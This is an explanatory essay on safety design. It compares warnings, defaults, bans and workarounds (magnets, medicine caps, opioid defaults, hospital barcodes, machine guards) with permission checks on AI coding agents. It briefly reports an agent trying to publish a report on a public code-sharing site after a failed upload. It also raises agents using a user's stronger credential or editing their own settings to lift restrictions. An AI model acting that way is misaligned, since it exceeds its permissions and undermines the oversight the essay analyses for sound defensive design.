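BMJ Group's *Thousands of young children worldwide still swallowing magnets despite increased regs* reports that an international review of 96 studies linked bans to fewer cases. The reviewers found only ten national or regional policies and often lacked comparable data, so their finding adds modest support to the American evidence.

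Warnings did little to stop injuries from high-powered magnets, partly because the magnets are too small to carry a label. The warning is on the box, so a child who finds a loose magnet on the carpet or gets one from a friend at school may not see it. In *Warning labels and high-powered magnet exposures*, Middelberg, Leonard and colleagues (2022) found that warnings were present in 28 cases, about a quarter of those they could assess, and that only 13 families had read them. Almost half the respondents thought the magnets were children's toys.

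The regulator also lists at least 68 incidents in which the product carried a warning about magnets attracting each other inside the body. This count is weak evidence that warnings fail, because nobody knows how many families heeded the same warning and avoided an accident. A more convincing argument against relying on warnings is that the label can be missing when someone uses the product. An agent's approval prompt has a similar weakness when the user approves a script that someone else later runs without seeing the prompt.

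### Child-resistant packaging

Child-resistant caps are meant to stop young children while only slowing adults. Under US rules, manufacturers test packaging on children aged 42 to 51 months. At least 85% must fail to open it within five minutes, and at least 80% must still fail after a demonstration and another five minutes. At least 90% of a panel of adults aged 50 to 70 must be able to open and close it. Packaging can therefore pass even if some children open it. It does much less to stop older children, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission rejected it as a solution for magnets because most of the children who swallow them are five or older.

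The United States required child-resistant caps for aspirin in 1972 and for most prescription medicines taken by mouth in 1974. Rodgers (1996), an economist at the Consumer Product Safety Commission, estimated that the caps on prescription medicines prevented about 460 deaths of children under five between 1974 and 1992. The death rate was up to 45% lower than Rodgers estimated it would have been without the caps, after accounting for changes in medicine use and the general decline in accidental child deaths.

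The economist Viscusi (1984), however, found no clear benefit from the caps on aspirin and argued that they made parents less careful, a response now known as the lulling effect. Some parents also found the caps so awkward that they left bottles open. Viscusi estimated that the loss of caution led to about 3,500 additional poisonings a year from painkillers. Rodgers counted deaths from prescription drugs, while Viscusi counted poisonings from aspirin and other products, so a cap could prevent many deaths and still make some parents careless.

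A patient can ask the pharmacist for an ordinary cap instead of a child-resistant one, which helps people with arthritis but leaves visiting grandchildren unprotected. A server could apply the principle of the child-resistant cap by requiring a code from the user's phone before it permanently deletes a branch. This would stop an agent that can't read the phone, and entering the code would take the user only a few seconds.

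### Proposition 65

California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to listed chemicals that can cause cancer or reproductive harm. The list has about 900 entries. Businesses must warn about a chemical that causes cancer if the exposure would cause at least one extra case of cancer among 100,000 people over a lifetime.

Businesses have a strong reason to warn too often. An unnecessary warning costs almost nothing, but a missing one can cost up to $2,500 a day for each violation, and private parties who sue can keep a quarter of the penalty. As a result, Californians see warnings on furniture and in hotels and car parks. In 2018 a judge ruled that coffee sellers had to warn customers about acrylamide, a chemical that forms when coffee beans are roasted. The state exempted coffee the following year.

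A warning is informative only if it appears more often where the danger is greater. If 95% of dangerous places and 90% of safe ones display the sign, seeing it raises the chance of danger from 2% to only about 2.1%. Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser use the phrase "wolf or puppy" for this problem, in which readers get the same alarm for a large risk and a tiny one. From 2028, even the short version of the warning will have to name at least one chemical, but most people still can't judge how much danger they face from a chemical's name.

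The law's supporters have better evidence that it changes what companies make. Gillette removed a listed solvent from its Liquid Paper correction fluid rather than put a warning on the bottle. Researchers at Silent Spring Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed people at 32 businesses, and 78% said the law had led them to reformulate products. These are self-reports from companies that agreed to take part, but reformulating is a plausible response to the threat of a lawsuit or an embarrassing label.

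Some of the same researchers studied chemicals in people's bodies. After California listed bisphenol A, used in some plastics, its levels fell by about 15%. Levels of bisphenol S, a close substitute that may have similar effects, rose by about 20%. Other pressures on manufacturers also changed over this period, so the whole fall can't be attributed to the law. The switch to bisphenol S may also have reduced the benefit of that fall.

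Proposition 65 may therefore work better as pressure on manufacturers than as information for shoppers. Approval prompts put little such pressure on the company that makes an agent, because they take up the user's time and attention rather than the company's. The company would have more reason to design safer actions if it had to report how many prompts its users saw and how few they refused.

### Applying the order to branch deletion

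In the branch case, a team following the engineers' order would first make deletion recoverable. In Git, the software most programmers use to manage versions of their code, deleting a branch removes only its name, and the work often stays on the server until a routine clean-up. The team can set the server to keep every deleted branch under a hidden name for 30 days, where the agent can't erase it, so that colleagues can restore any they still need.

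This avoids most of the objection to removing hazards, because the user keeps nearly all the benefit of the deletion. It also changes the expected costs. If restoring a branch took $50 of a colleague's time in the worked example, letting the agent delete it without asking would be better than having even an excellent reviewer check first. The team should test that it can actually restore branches, because otherwise the archive may make people careless without protecting them.

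The team can then give the agent a restricted credential, which lets it update its own branches but not delete anyone else's or overwrite their history. This is useful when the server can't keep deleted branches, but the user has to clean up colleagues' branches by hand. The restriction fails if the agent can find the user's more powerful credential on the same machine.

The remaining deletions call for a prompt. For example, someone who saved a password in a branch by mistake may want every copy gone, but a 30-day archive would keep one. The agent could prepare the permanent deletion and ask the user to approve it, warning that nobody will be able to restore the branch.

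## Can a default setting replace a ban?

Unlike a ban, a default lets people choose something else. If most people keep a safe default, a designer might get nearly all the safety of a ban without the kind of backlash that ended America's seat belt interlocks. Whether this works depends on why people keep the default.

### Why people stay with a default

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) describes three usual explanations for why people keep defaults. The first is effort, since leaving a default takes at least a click, and people may not look at the other options if the default seems good enough. The second is implied recommendation, where people take the default as advice from whoever set it. The third is that people may treat the default as something they already have, so they judge the alternatives by what they would give up, and losses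 weigh more heavily than equal gains.

Under all three explanations of why people keep defaults, a default should work worst on the people who most want to do something else, and these are often the people a ban is meant to stop. Suppose a programmer badly wants an agent to run without any checks. If only effort keeps people on the default, the programmer will change the setting as soon as the benefit is worth the trouble. If people keep the default because they take it as advice, a programmer who has already decided has little use for it, and people who distrust whoever set the default are less likely to follow it. A sense of loss could remain even if switching takes no effort, but a strong enough wish to switch outweighs it.

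*Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, reports that people's response to a nudge (a change in how options are presented that leaves them all available) depends on whether they already wanted the option it favours, not on whether they are told about the nudge. A designer can therefore probably be open about a default without weakening it.

Jachimowicz and colleagues had two people rate how strongly each default in earlier studies implied a recommendation, felt like the existing state of affairs, or took effort to change. Defaults had larger effects when they scored higher on the first two, but effort made no measurable difference. This is weak evidence that effort doesn't matter, because the raters agreed only moderately about effort, and most developers know that a setting three menus deep is harder to change than a box on a form.

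### How much defaults change choices

The best-known example is organ donation. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) describes an experiment by Johnson and Goldstein (2003) in which 82% of participants chose to donate when donation was the default, and 42% did when not donating was the default. When participants had to choose without a default, 79% agreed to donate. Compared with that rate, making donation the default raised donation by only 3 percentage points, while the opposite default lowered it by 37. White also cites a study in which 86% of new employees joined a retirement plan when joining was the default and 50% did when it was not.

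Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 comparisons of default settings, covering 73,675 people. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% interval 0.53 to 0.83). For yes-or-no choices, the increase was about 27 percentage points. But the results varied widely. The default clearly raised uptake in 46 comparisons, had no clear effect in ten and lowered it in two. Defaults worked better for consumer purchases and less well for environmental choices.

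Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined 447 effects from nudges of every kind and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations. According to *How well do nudges work*, a summary of their paper, about 15% of nudges may backfire. The 0.43 average will be too high if researchers or journals left failed nudges unpublished. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected for this in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and got an average of 0.04.

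| Type of nudge | Average before correction | Average after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Information, such as clearer labels | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Structure, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 |

Maier and colleagues treat the evidence on structural nudges as undecided because the corrected average effect could be anywhere from zero to 0.43. The average rose to 0.23 when they used only the most precise result from each study. Defaults are only one kind of structural nudge, so neither result is an estimate for defaults alone.

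*No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) used another method and also got an average near zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that both corrections assume the true effects spread evenly on either side of their average. Because few published nudges backfired, the corrections treat many failures as missing. But the published results would look much the same if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot, and hardly any failures were missing, so the data cannot show which is true.

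According to Replication Index, nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26, even under Maier's model. This fairly answers the claim that nudges never work, but it is less useful to a designer choosing a new default, who doesn't know in advance whether it will work. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, questions whether any average means much when the nudges are so different. For example, Mertens and colleagues included a study in which a cafeteria served larger portions and customers ate more.

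Newer reviews also find small average effects. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) combined 269 earlier meta-analyses of incentives, nudges and other methods, and found an average effect of 0.17 standard deviations before correction and 0.06 after. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about attempts to change environmental behaviour without payments.

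Defaults probably do better than most other nudges. The uncorrected average effects are 0.68 for defaults, 0.23 for healthy-eating nudges and 0.32 for messages comparing households' energy use. When Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for publication bias, they found signs that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing, though they warn that such tests are unreliable when results vary this much. Still, 27 points is too much to expect from a new default in a busy workplace. Hospitals are a better guide because they have tested defaults on professionals making real decisions.

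### Default quantities of opioids

When a doctor prescribes an opioid painkiller, the software may fill in a default number of tablets, which the doctor can change. American hospitals have lowered these defaults, hoping that fewer patients will become dependent or have tablets left over for someone else to misuse.

*Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* (Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial at 36 clinics and emergency departments in New York, covering 21,331 patients. Half the sites got a default of ten tablets for new prescriptions. The others kept their existing settings, which were usually 30 tablets or blank. The new default cut the average prescription by 2.1 tablets and raised the share of prescriptions for ten tablets or fewer by 7.6 percentage points.

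A trial in two Californian emergency departments found an effect of similar size. Every four weeks, the researchers randomly set the default to 5, 10 or 15 tablets or left it blank, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Each extra tablet in the default added about 0.19 tablets to the average prescription, according to HealthDay (2020), so lowering the default by ten tablets would reduce the average prescription by about two.

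The New York results also allow a rough comparison with a ban. With the new default, 54.1% of prescriptions were for ten tablets or fewer. Without it, the share would have been about 46.5%, and the other 53.5% would have been for more than ten. A ten-tablet limit that everyone obeyed would have prevented all of those larger prescriptions, while the default prevented about a seventh of them, equal to 7.6% of all prescriptions.

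That doesn't make the limit a better policy, because some patients need more than ten tablets. Even the default may have given some patients too few. In an exploratory analysis, the default appeared to raise repeat prescriptions by 4.8 percentage points and emergency visits by 1.7 percentage points among patients on stronger opioids, compared with those on weaker ones. Seven other hospitals cut their default quantity by a third in 2023, and Consultant360 reports a modest rise in refills afterwards.

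Real limits also stop less than a perfect limit would. North Carolina's law caps a first opioid prescription at five days' supply for acute pain and seven days' after surgery. But *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* notes that the law sets no limit on the length of a second prescription and doesn't specify how to enforce the cap.

### When a default makes careful people less careful

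Doctors at two emergency departments in Philadelphia had to type the number of opioid tablets they were prescribing until 2015, when the departments moved to software with a default of ten. Delgado, Shofer and colleagues (2018), in *Association between Electronic Medical Record Implementation of Default Opioid Prescription Quantities*, compared 3,264 prescriptions from before and after the change. The shares in the table come from Penn LDI (2018), a health policy institute.

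| Tablets prescribed | No default | Default of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 20.4% | 15.4% |
| 10 | 20.6% | 43.3% |
| 11–19 | 33.5% | 20.1% |
| 20 | 22.8% | 16.1% |
| More than 20 | 2.8% | 5.1% |

The share of prescriptions for exactly ten tablets doubled, but the average number of tablets did not change. Some doctors who would have prescribed 15 tablets now prescribed ten, and so did some who would have prescribed six. Delgado and colleagues advise hospitals to start with a default equal to the lowest quantity that doctors already prescribe, so that it doesn't lead any doctor to prescribe more.

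Prescriptions for more than 20 tablets also became more common, and half of them were for exactly 28 tablets. That was the default on a second list, which doctors could open if they wanted a number other than ten. People who decline one default may simply accept the next.

A default that is too high can do harm on its own. *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* (Lord, Walker and colleagues, 2026) examines a Memphis emergency department that removed a default of 20 tablets from opioid prescriptions. The average prescription fell from 18.2 tablets to 15.4. The study had no control group, and national scrutiny of opioid prescribing was growing at the time, so removing the default may not explain the whole drop. Surgical trainees hardly changed how much they prescribed, possibly because they had learned to treat 20 tablets as normal. If so, a bad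 default can keep affecting people's choices after it is removed.

### Auto mode as a default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, in which a classifier rather than the user decides whether to allow actions, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In October it announced the same change for most Claude apps on those plans, starting at the end of the month. Anthropic did not change pinned defaults. Users who had chosen a different default without pinning it might see one prompt asking whether to switch. On Enterprise plans, auto mode was optional at first, and Anthropic promised to email administrators before changing the default. Administrators can set a default for their whole organisation or turn auto mode off entirely. Garner Health, a customer, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees.

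All three reasons for staying with a default apply here. A new user gets auto mode without doing anything, can reasonably take it as Anthropic's advice, and will soon think of it as the normal way to work. Anthropic announced the change a week before it began, so the announcement doesn't include data on how many people kept auto mode on.

Like the ten-tablet default, auto mode probably changes the behavior of both people who were less cautious than the default and people who were more cautious. Users who approved everything without reading now have a classifier that catches most dangerous commands. Users who read every command may stop, although they might have caught something the classifier misses. The study of paid testers suggests that the first group is much larger. But Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so a programmer who moves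 from a test project to a live system has to remember to leave auto mode.

The Philadelphia doctors who ended up at 28 tablets also show why it matters what users choose when they dislike a default. A user annoyed by false blocks could return to manual approval or turn off permission checks altogether, as many people already had. If the least protected mode is the easiest to reach, the default may leave some people in more danger than before.

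### Actions that nobody listed

A permission system also needs a default for actions that its rules don't mention. Under "deny unless listed", the agent may do only what someone has permitted, while "allow unless listed" lets it do anything that nobody has forbidden. Both defaults can treat every foreseen action the same way, but the first blocks an unforeseen action and the second allows it.

Anthropic describes such a case from its own offices. Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and when the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Someone listing forbidden actions for this task might have thought of email or personal cloud storage, but probably not of a code-sharing site. The report would have become public under a default of "allow unless listed", whereas "deny unless listed" would have required the agent to stop and ask. Auto mode's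 classifier blocked the action, and the user decided what to do next.

Computer security has favoured denying actions by default for decades. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) recommended this in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* because it makes mistakes easier to notice. When a harmless action is missing from the list of permitted ones, it fails and a user complains, whereas a dangerous action missing from a list of forbidden ones goes unnoticed until it does damage.

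The drawback of "deny unless listed" is that an agent constantly does harmless things nobody listed. A programmer who has to permit each one will be tempted to write a rule that covers them all, which effectively removes the default. By June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written their own allow rules for shell commands. Five per cent of users allowed every command, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers nearly equivalent, such as allowing anything that starts with "python".

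A team can avoid much of this by setting different defaults in different places. Inside a sandbox, where mistakes are easy to undo, the agent can do anything that isn't forbidden. It needs a listed permission to send data out or change a shared server. In the branch case, the agent could delete local copies freely, but a newly installed tool that could delete branches on the server would not work until someone permitted it. The team should try an unlisted action before relying on this, because a product's manual may be unclear about how unlisted actions are handled, as GitLab's is.

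### How much of a ban's protection survives

A default that takes one keystroke to change leaves people almost completely free, but it stops only those who don't care much about changing it. Making the setting harder to find or requiring a written reason would stop more people, but leave them less free. If the setting is hard enough to change, the default is a ban in practice. The agent itself must not be able to change the setting. Effort and habit deter people, but an agent that can edit its own settings file could remove a restriction in seconds to finish a task.

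The number of people who want to change the default matters even more. If hardly anyone does, a default protects nearly everyone, but a ban would barely limit anyone's freedom and would also stop the few who changed the setting by mistake. When many people want the risky option, as doctors did with larger prescriptions, a default leaves them free to choose it but loses most of the protection. Defaults are most useful between these cases, when most people have no strong preference and a few have a good reason to choose differently. Deleting branches from a server fits this case fairly well.

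Protection also depends on how long a change lasts. The opioid default came back with every new prescription, so a doctor who typed 30 for one patient saw ten again for the next. Bachhuber and colleagues found that the default's effect persisted for 18 months and grew slightly. An agent's settings often work differently, because a user who clicks "don't ask again" may never see the question again. Suppose 2% of the users who still have a safeguard turn it off each week. If the change is permanent, only about 35% will still have the safeguard after a year. If the safeguard returns at the start of the next week, 98% will have it at any time. An override that expires is much safer, although people who must renew it every week may start renewing it without thinking.

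Even a default that nearly everyone keeps can fail to protect something they share. If 20 programmers use the same server and each independently has a 5% chance of having turned off the safeguard, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them has. Each programmer's own files are still fairly safe, but a single unprotected agent with access to the shared branches could delete them for everyone, which is another reason to put the rule on the server.

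## How do warnings and blocks affect trust and circumvention?

People who switch off a safeguard have often lost trust in it, and people who stop watching an agent may trust its safeguard too much. Alarm researchers distinguish two kinds of trust that explain how both can happen. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance as the tendency to act when an alarm sounds, and reliance as the tendency to do nothing while it is silent. A programmer is complying when they stop to read an approval prompt, and relying when they go to lunch because no prompt has appeared.

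False alarms should reduce only compliance, because they give no reason to doubt the alarm's silence, and misses should reduce only reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this prediction in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006). They asked 32 students to steady a drifting ball with a joystick while watching a gauge that was hard to read. The gauge left its safe range on 40 of 80 trials, and the student then had to press a key.

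One group of students had no alarm, and a second had a perfect one. The third group's alarm caught every fault but also sounded on 32 of the 40 trials that had no fault. The fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 faults. The researchers told students which kind of error to expect.

| Alarm | Seconds to respond to a fault when the alarm sounded | Accuracy at spotting faults (d′) |
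|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 (no alarm) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.41 | 3.20 |
| Many false alarms | 1.69 | 2.04 |
| Many misses | 0.37 | 2.61 |

Students whose alarm missed some faults still responded as fast when it sounded as students with a perfect alarm. But they stopped assuming that silence meant there was no fault and checked the gauge themselves, catching 95% of the faults the alarm missed.

False alarms damaged both kinds of trust. Students whose alarm sometimes sounded falsely took about four times as long to respond to a real alarm as students with a perfect one, probably because they checked the gauge first. They also controlled the ball worse before any alarm had sounded, which suggests that they were watching the gauge even though their alarm never missed a fault. Their joystick error averaged 243, compared with 182 for students whose alarm missed faults and roughly 100 to 130 for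 the other two groups. The gap between 243 and 182 could be due to chance. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more than misses and may conclude that the alarm is generally unreliable, but they did not test this.

Wickens and Colcombe's student pilots, by contrast, did better at their other task when their alert gave more false alarms. But that alert was right 72% of the time when it sounded, compared with 56% for the alert in Dixon's experiment. People may tolerate false alarms up to some point and then stop trusting the whole system, but these experiments were small and used different tasks, so they can't show where that point is.

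In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call relying too much on automation "misuse" and neglecting it "disuse", and name false alarms as a common cause of disuse. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) argue that designers should aim for trust that matches what the automation can do, rather than as much trust as possible.

A classifier that blocks an agent's actions could easily lead users to think it is too strict when it blocks and dependable when it doesn't, whatever its true error rates. Users notice false positives because their work stops, but they may never learn of a harmful action the classifier let through.

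### Barcode checks in hospitals

A person can ignore a warning they distrust, but they need a workaround to get past a block. Whether they use one depends on how often the block obstructs legitimate work, how easy the workaround is, and whether a permitted exception is available and quick enough to use.

In many hospitals, a nurse has to scan a barcode on the patient's wristband and another on the medicine before giving it. A computer compares both with the doctor's order and raises an alert if they don't match. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses at work, interviewed staff, sat in on safety meetings and analysed a month of computer records from four of the hospitals.

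A study of barcode scanning in hospitals found 15 kinds of workaround. Some nurses kept spare copies of patients' barcodes on doorframes, supply cupboards or belt rings, and scanned those instead of the wristbands. Some scanned one package several times when a dose needed several packages, although another package might have held a different drug. Others muted the alarms to avoid waking patients. The computer could then record a correct scan when nobody had checked the patient or the drug.

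Koppel and colleagues identified 31 causes of workarounds to hospital barcode scanning, and most were ordinary obstacles. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands, batteries died, and some computer carts were too big for the patients' rooms. On some packages, a label reminding staff to scan the barcode covered it. A pharmacy might also send two 20 mg tablets when the scanner would accept only the barcode for a 40 mg one.

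The nurses were allowed to override the check if they recorded a reason, and they did so for 10.3% of medicines and 4.2% of patient checks. These figures don't measure workarounds such as scanning a copy on the doorframe, which require no override. An override at least records that the check did not happen.

The recorded reasons mostly concern equipment. For 24,620 of the 31,772 medicine overrides, nurses reported only that something would not scan. For 3,631 of the 6,035 patient overrides, the wristband was missing or unreadable. Hardly anyone wrote that scanning was unnecessary. Nurses had a reason to blame the equipment rather than themselves, but the researchers directly observed many of the same faults.

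The checks still prevented many mistakes. Over one year at four of the hospitals, 23,828 alerts apparently led staff to change the drug or the patient. A safeguard can therefore be worth having even when people regularly get around it.

Newer evidence suggests that the problem has persisted. Mulac and colleagues (2021) watched 44 nurses in a Norwegian hospital and found that they did not scan 29% of medicines or 20% of patients' wristbands. The Patient Safety Solutions newsletter *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) cites their study as evidence that problems remain "rampant". It also describes the first nurse its author watched using a new barcode system. The medicine's label was smudged, so the nurse copied one from the ordering software and bypassed the check.

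### Defeated machine guards

Factory workers defeat safeguards for similar reasons. Many machines have a switch that stops them when someone opens the door. A worker can attach a spare part to the switch so that the machine runs with the door open.

Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, studied how often workers in German metalworking bypassed protective devices. They didn't count bypassed devices directly but collected 940 questionnaires, about two-thirds of them from inspectors and company safety specialists. Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006), in *Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines*, report that respondents estimated, on average, that workers had defeated 14% of protective devices permanently and another 23% temporarily. The company specialists gave a lower total estimate, just under a third.

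Time accounted for 43% of the reasons given in the questionnaire. The full report, available from DGUV, the umbrella body for Germany's public accident insurers, divides these into working faster (22%), time or performance pressure (14%) and raising output (7%).

The researchers also analysed 202 defeated guards that inspectors had found or staff had pointed out. Some machines had operating modes that nobody could use with the guard in place. On others, the person making adjustments could not see the work. Most of the machines were recent models with the CE mark, a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European safety rules, so old technology was not the main cause. Operators rated the danger much lower than inspectors did, and many had faced no consequences for defeating a guard.

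DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a second survey, of 839 people between 2020 and 2022. Respondents estimated that workers had defeated the safeguards on 27.2% of machines, 10% permanently and 17.2% for particular tasks. This figure covers all industries, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier survey's 37%. In wood and metal companies, the closest match to the earlier sample, the estimate was 39.6%. The surveys asked slightly different questions and recruited people differently, so they cannot establish a trend, but the results show no sign of improvement in metalworking. Even so, 57% of respondents believed the problem had declined over the previous ten years.

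The second survey also shows that people defeat guards more when the guards obstruct their work. Respondents most often named fault-finding (63%), setting up (52%) and repair (51%) as the tasks for which people defeat guards, all of which require seeing the machine move. Forty-five per cent said workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards such as doors. Only 15% said so of light barriers and similar devices, which stop the machine when someone gets too close but otherwise hinder the work less.

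Managers often allowed safeguards to be defeated. Half the respondents said a superior had known about a defeated safeguard. In companies that tolerated the practice, respondents estimated that 33% of machines had defeated safeguards, compared with 22.9% elsewhere, and 36.8% reported an accident caused by a defeated safeguard, compared with 17.9%. Each respondent answered all these questions, so a pessimistic one could have given higher answers throughout. Still, a manager who wants the output and ignores an open guard door removes one of the few deterrents to defeating the guard.

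Safeguards on agents can obstruct work, as a safety door does when it hides a machine from the person repairing it. If a classifier refuses every deletion on a server, a programmer who has to clear out branches every Friday will probably find a mode without the classifier. A server that keeps deleted branches for 30 days rarely gets in anyone's way.

### Does forbidding something make people want it more?

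In *A Theory of Psychological Reactance*, Brehm (1966) proposed that people who lose a freedom they thought they had feel an urge to restore it, and may find the forbidden option more attractive. If so, people should try harder to get around a hard block than a warning, even when the block doesn't slow them down.

*Elimination of Phosphate Detergents and Psychological Reactance* (Mazis, Settle and Leslie, 1973) compared shoppers in Miami, which had banned phosphate detergents, with shoppers in Tampa, where they were still legal. The Miami shoppers rated phosphate detergents as more effective than the Tampa shoppers did. This is some evidence for reactance theory, but the two cities may have differed in other ways. Phosphates also help detergents clean, so people who had to switch may have noticed the difference.

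The evidence that reactance drives people to circumvent safeguards at work is weak. Koppel and colleagues found no malicious workarounds, and nurses mostly blamed equipment for theirs. Inconvenience also explains the German figures better than reactance does, because workers defeat light barriers less often than doors, though both restrict them in much the same way. Even the American drivers who disconnected their seat belt interlocks had practical complaints.

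None of this rules out reactance. Few people would write on a form that they defeated a guard because they dislike taking orders, and resentment could affect how much inconvenience someone will tolerate. A better test would give two groups the same block with the same delay, but describe it to one group as a prohibition and to the other as a technical limit. If the first group worked around it more, reactance would be a likely explanation. Until someone runs such a test on users of agents, designers have better grounds for reducing obstruction than for softening the wording of refusals.

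### Switching off the warnings

A warning leaves people free to go ahead, but each prompt takes time, and many users of Claude Code have found ways to stop the prompts appearing. According to Anthropic, about half of active command-line users had their own allow-rules for shell commands in June 2026, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% of users had clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or had used the mode that skips permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in that mode.

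Some of the choices behind these figures are sensible. The 62% includes people who turned off every check, but also people who only clicked "don't ask again" for a command that lists files, which loses them no protection. The allow-rules are more worrying, because nearly all the users who had written any had at least one broad enough to let almost any command through.

Anthropic provides these settings, so using them is technically an override, not circumvention, but the effect is close to that of a defeated door switch. The product still has its safeguard, but it no longer checks anything and may stay that way long after the task that prompted the change. The causes are also similar, since the prompts keep interrupting legitimate work and one click or setting gets rid of them.

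If a company chooses prompts because it expects people to evade blocks, people may therefore evade the prompts instead. But people also switch off blocks. Zhong and colleagues describe a user of Cursor, another coding agent, who turned off its deletion protection to let it remove some duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. Zhong and colleagues also found that sandboxes blocked ordinary work such as running tests. Some products then offered to run the failed command outside the sandbox, and the repeated offers pushed users to turn the sandbox off.

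Auto mode can test whether people are less likely to turn off checks when a block has few false positives. Gusto adopted it because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks. One company's motive isn't evidence that auto mode works, but the share of sessions that begin with checks turned off would be evidence of its effect. If that share falls well below a quarter now that auto mode is the default, the prompts were probably leading people to turn checks off. If it stays the same, many users may want no safeguard at all.

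### Feeling in control

People may also keep a weak safeguard because it makes them feel in control. In Yan's experiment, participants who wrote standing rules blocked less of the agent's overreach than those who approved every action. Yet participants afterwards reported a high sense of control in all three designs. Their ratings of control, effort, uncertainty, understanding and willingness to use the system did not differ reliably between the standing rules and either alternative.

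The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest difference. Participants also gave their ratings before they saw a final list of what the agent had done, and seeing the list might have changed some ratings.

People who wrote rules had some reason to feel in control, because they had personally approved most of the overreach that went ahead. They may have judged their control by how often they made a decision, whereas the blocking rate measures how often their decisions stopped the agent from exceeding its task.

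However, participants sometimes approved actions they had earlier said the agent should never take. Before the simulated day, they answered questions about example actions. In 56 cases, a participant ruled out an action but then wrote an "ask" rule that covered it, so they were later prompted about it. They approved 24 of these actions. Some may have changed their minds once they saw the details, and others may have just clicked "yes". Either way, asking users whether they feel in control is a poor test of a safeguard. A company would learn more by inserting harmless imitations of dangerous actions and counting how many get through.

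### Do people stop watching?

People have little reason to keep checking an agent when the block on it is usually right and rarely draws attention. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) describe apparent over-reliance on automation as a recognised source of bad outcomes. The danger is greatest when the automation misses something that the person would have caught alone.

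An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Effects of Incorrect Computer-aided Detection Output on Human Decision-making in Mammography* (Alberdi and colleagues, 2004), found this pattern in breast cancer screening. Twenty specialists read 60 sets of X-rays with a computer's marks showing where cancer might be. The researchers deliberately included many cancers that the computer had failed to mark correctly. Another 19 specialists read the same X-rays without the marks and found more of the cancers. The difference was greatest for those the computer had failed to mark. The researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random, and the computer was wrong far more often than it would be in a clinic, so the study shows the effect an error can have but not how often errors have that effect in practice.

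For agents, the loss of human vigilance may be small in routine work. Anthropic's paid testers caught almost nothing that the classifier had missed. A programmer who knows a live system well might catch much more. People who watch an agent also notice problems that a permission check doesn't cover, such as a misunderstood task or bad code.

Current data from real use cannot show whether users watch the agent less in auto mode. Sessions in auto mode contained less serious harm than those with manual approval, but that could be true even if users had stopped watching, provided the classifier caught more than they used to. Anthropic also reports that users of auto mode in its business plans complete about 25% more pull requests, which could be because they spend less time on prompts or because they read less of what the agent writes.

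A good experiment would randomly assign programmers to approval prompts, a block that notifies them, or a silent block. After several weeks, the researchers would let a harmless imitation of a dangerous action past each safeguard and record whether anyone noticed and how long it took. If people with the silent block noticed least, the silence would be harmful. The researchers could also track whether users still opened the log or read the agent's changes. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues did something similar in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracking pilots' eyes to see what they still checked. But looking less often isn't a problem if people still look at the right moments.

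Airport X-ray systems insert fake images of weapons into real luggage scans, so that screeners regularly have something to find and supervisors can see how many they miss. Planting fake attacks among an agent's actions a few times a month could help keep the people who review them alert too. The tests would take some attention, and the team would have to make sure that nobody mistook a real attack for a test.

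## Who should be able to override a safeguard?

Whoever can override a safeguard decides whether to take the risk. The usual argument for giving users that decision is based on liberty, and its best-known example comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to cross a bridge that others know is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, anyone may seize him and turn him back, because liberty means doing what one desires and he does not desire to fall into the river. But if he might not fall, others should warn him and then let him cross, since only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk.

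Mill would therefore accept a block that lasts until the man knows about the danger, but not one that continues after he knows and accepts it. Overruling a competent adult for that adult's own good is paternalism, which Mill opposed. He had no objection to warnings, even unwanted ones. In *On Liberty* he says that others may press advice on a man as long as "he himself is the final judge".

This argument assumes that the man understands the warning, is in a fit state to think about it, and would bear the loss alone. It also assumes that stopping him would take away his freedom to act. These assumptions are all weaker for someone using an agent.

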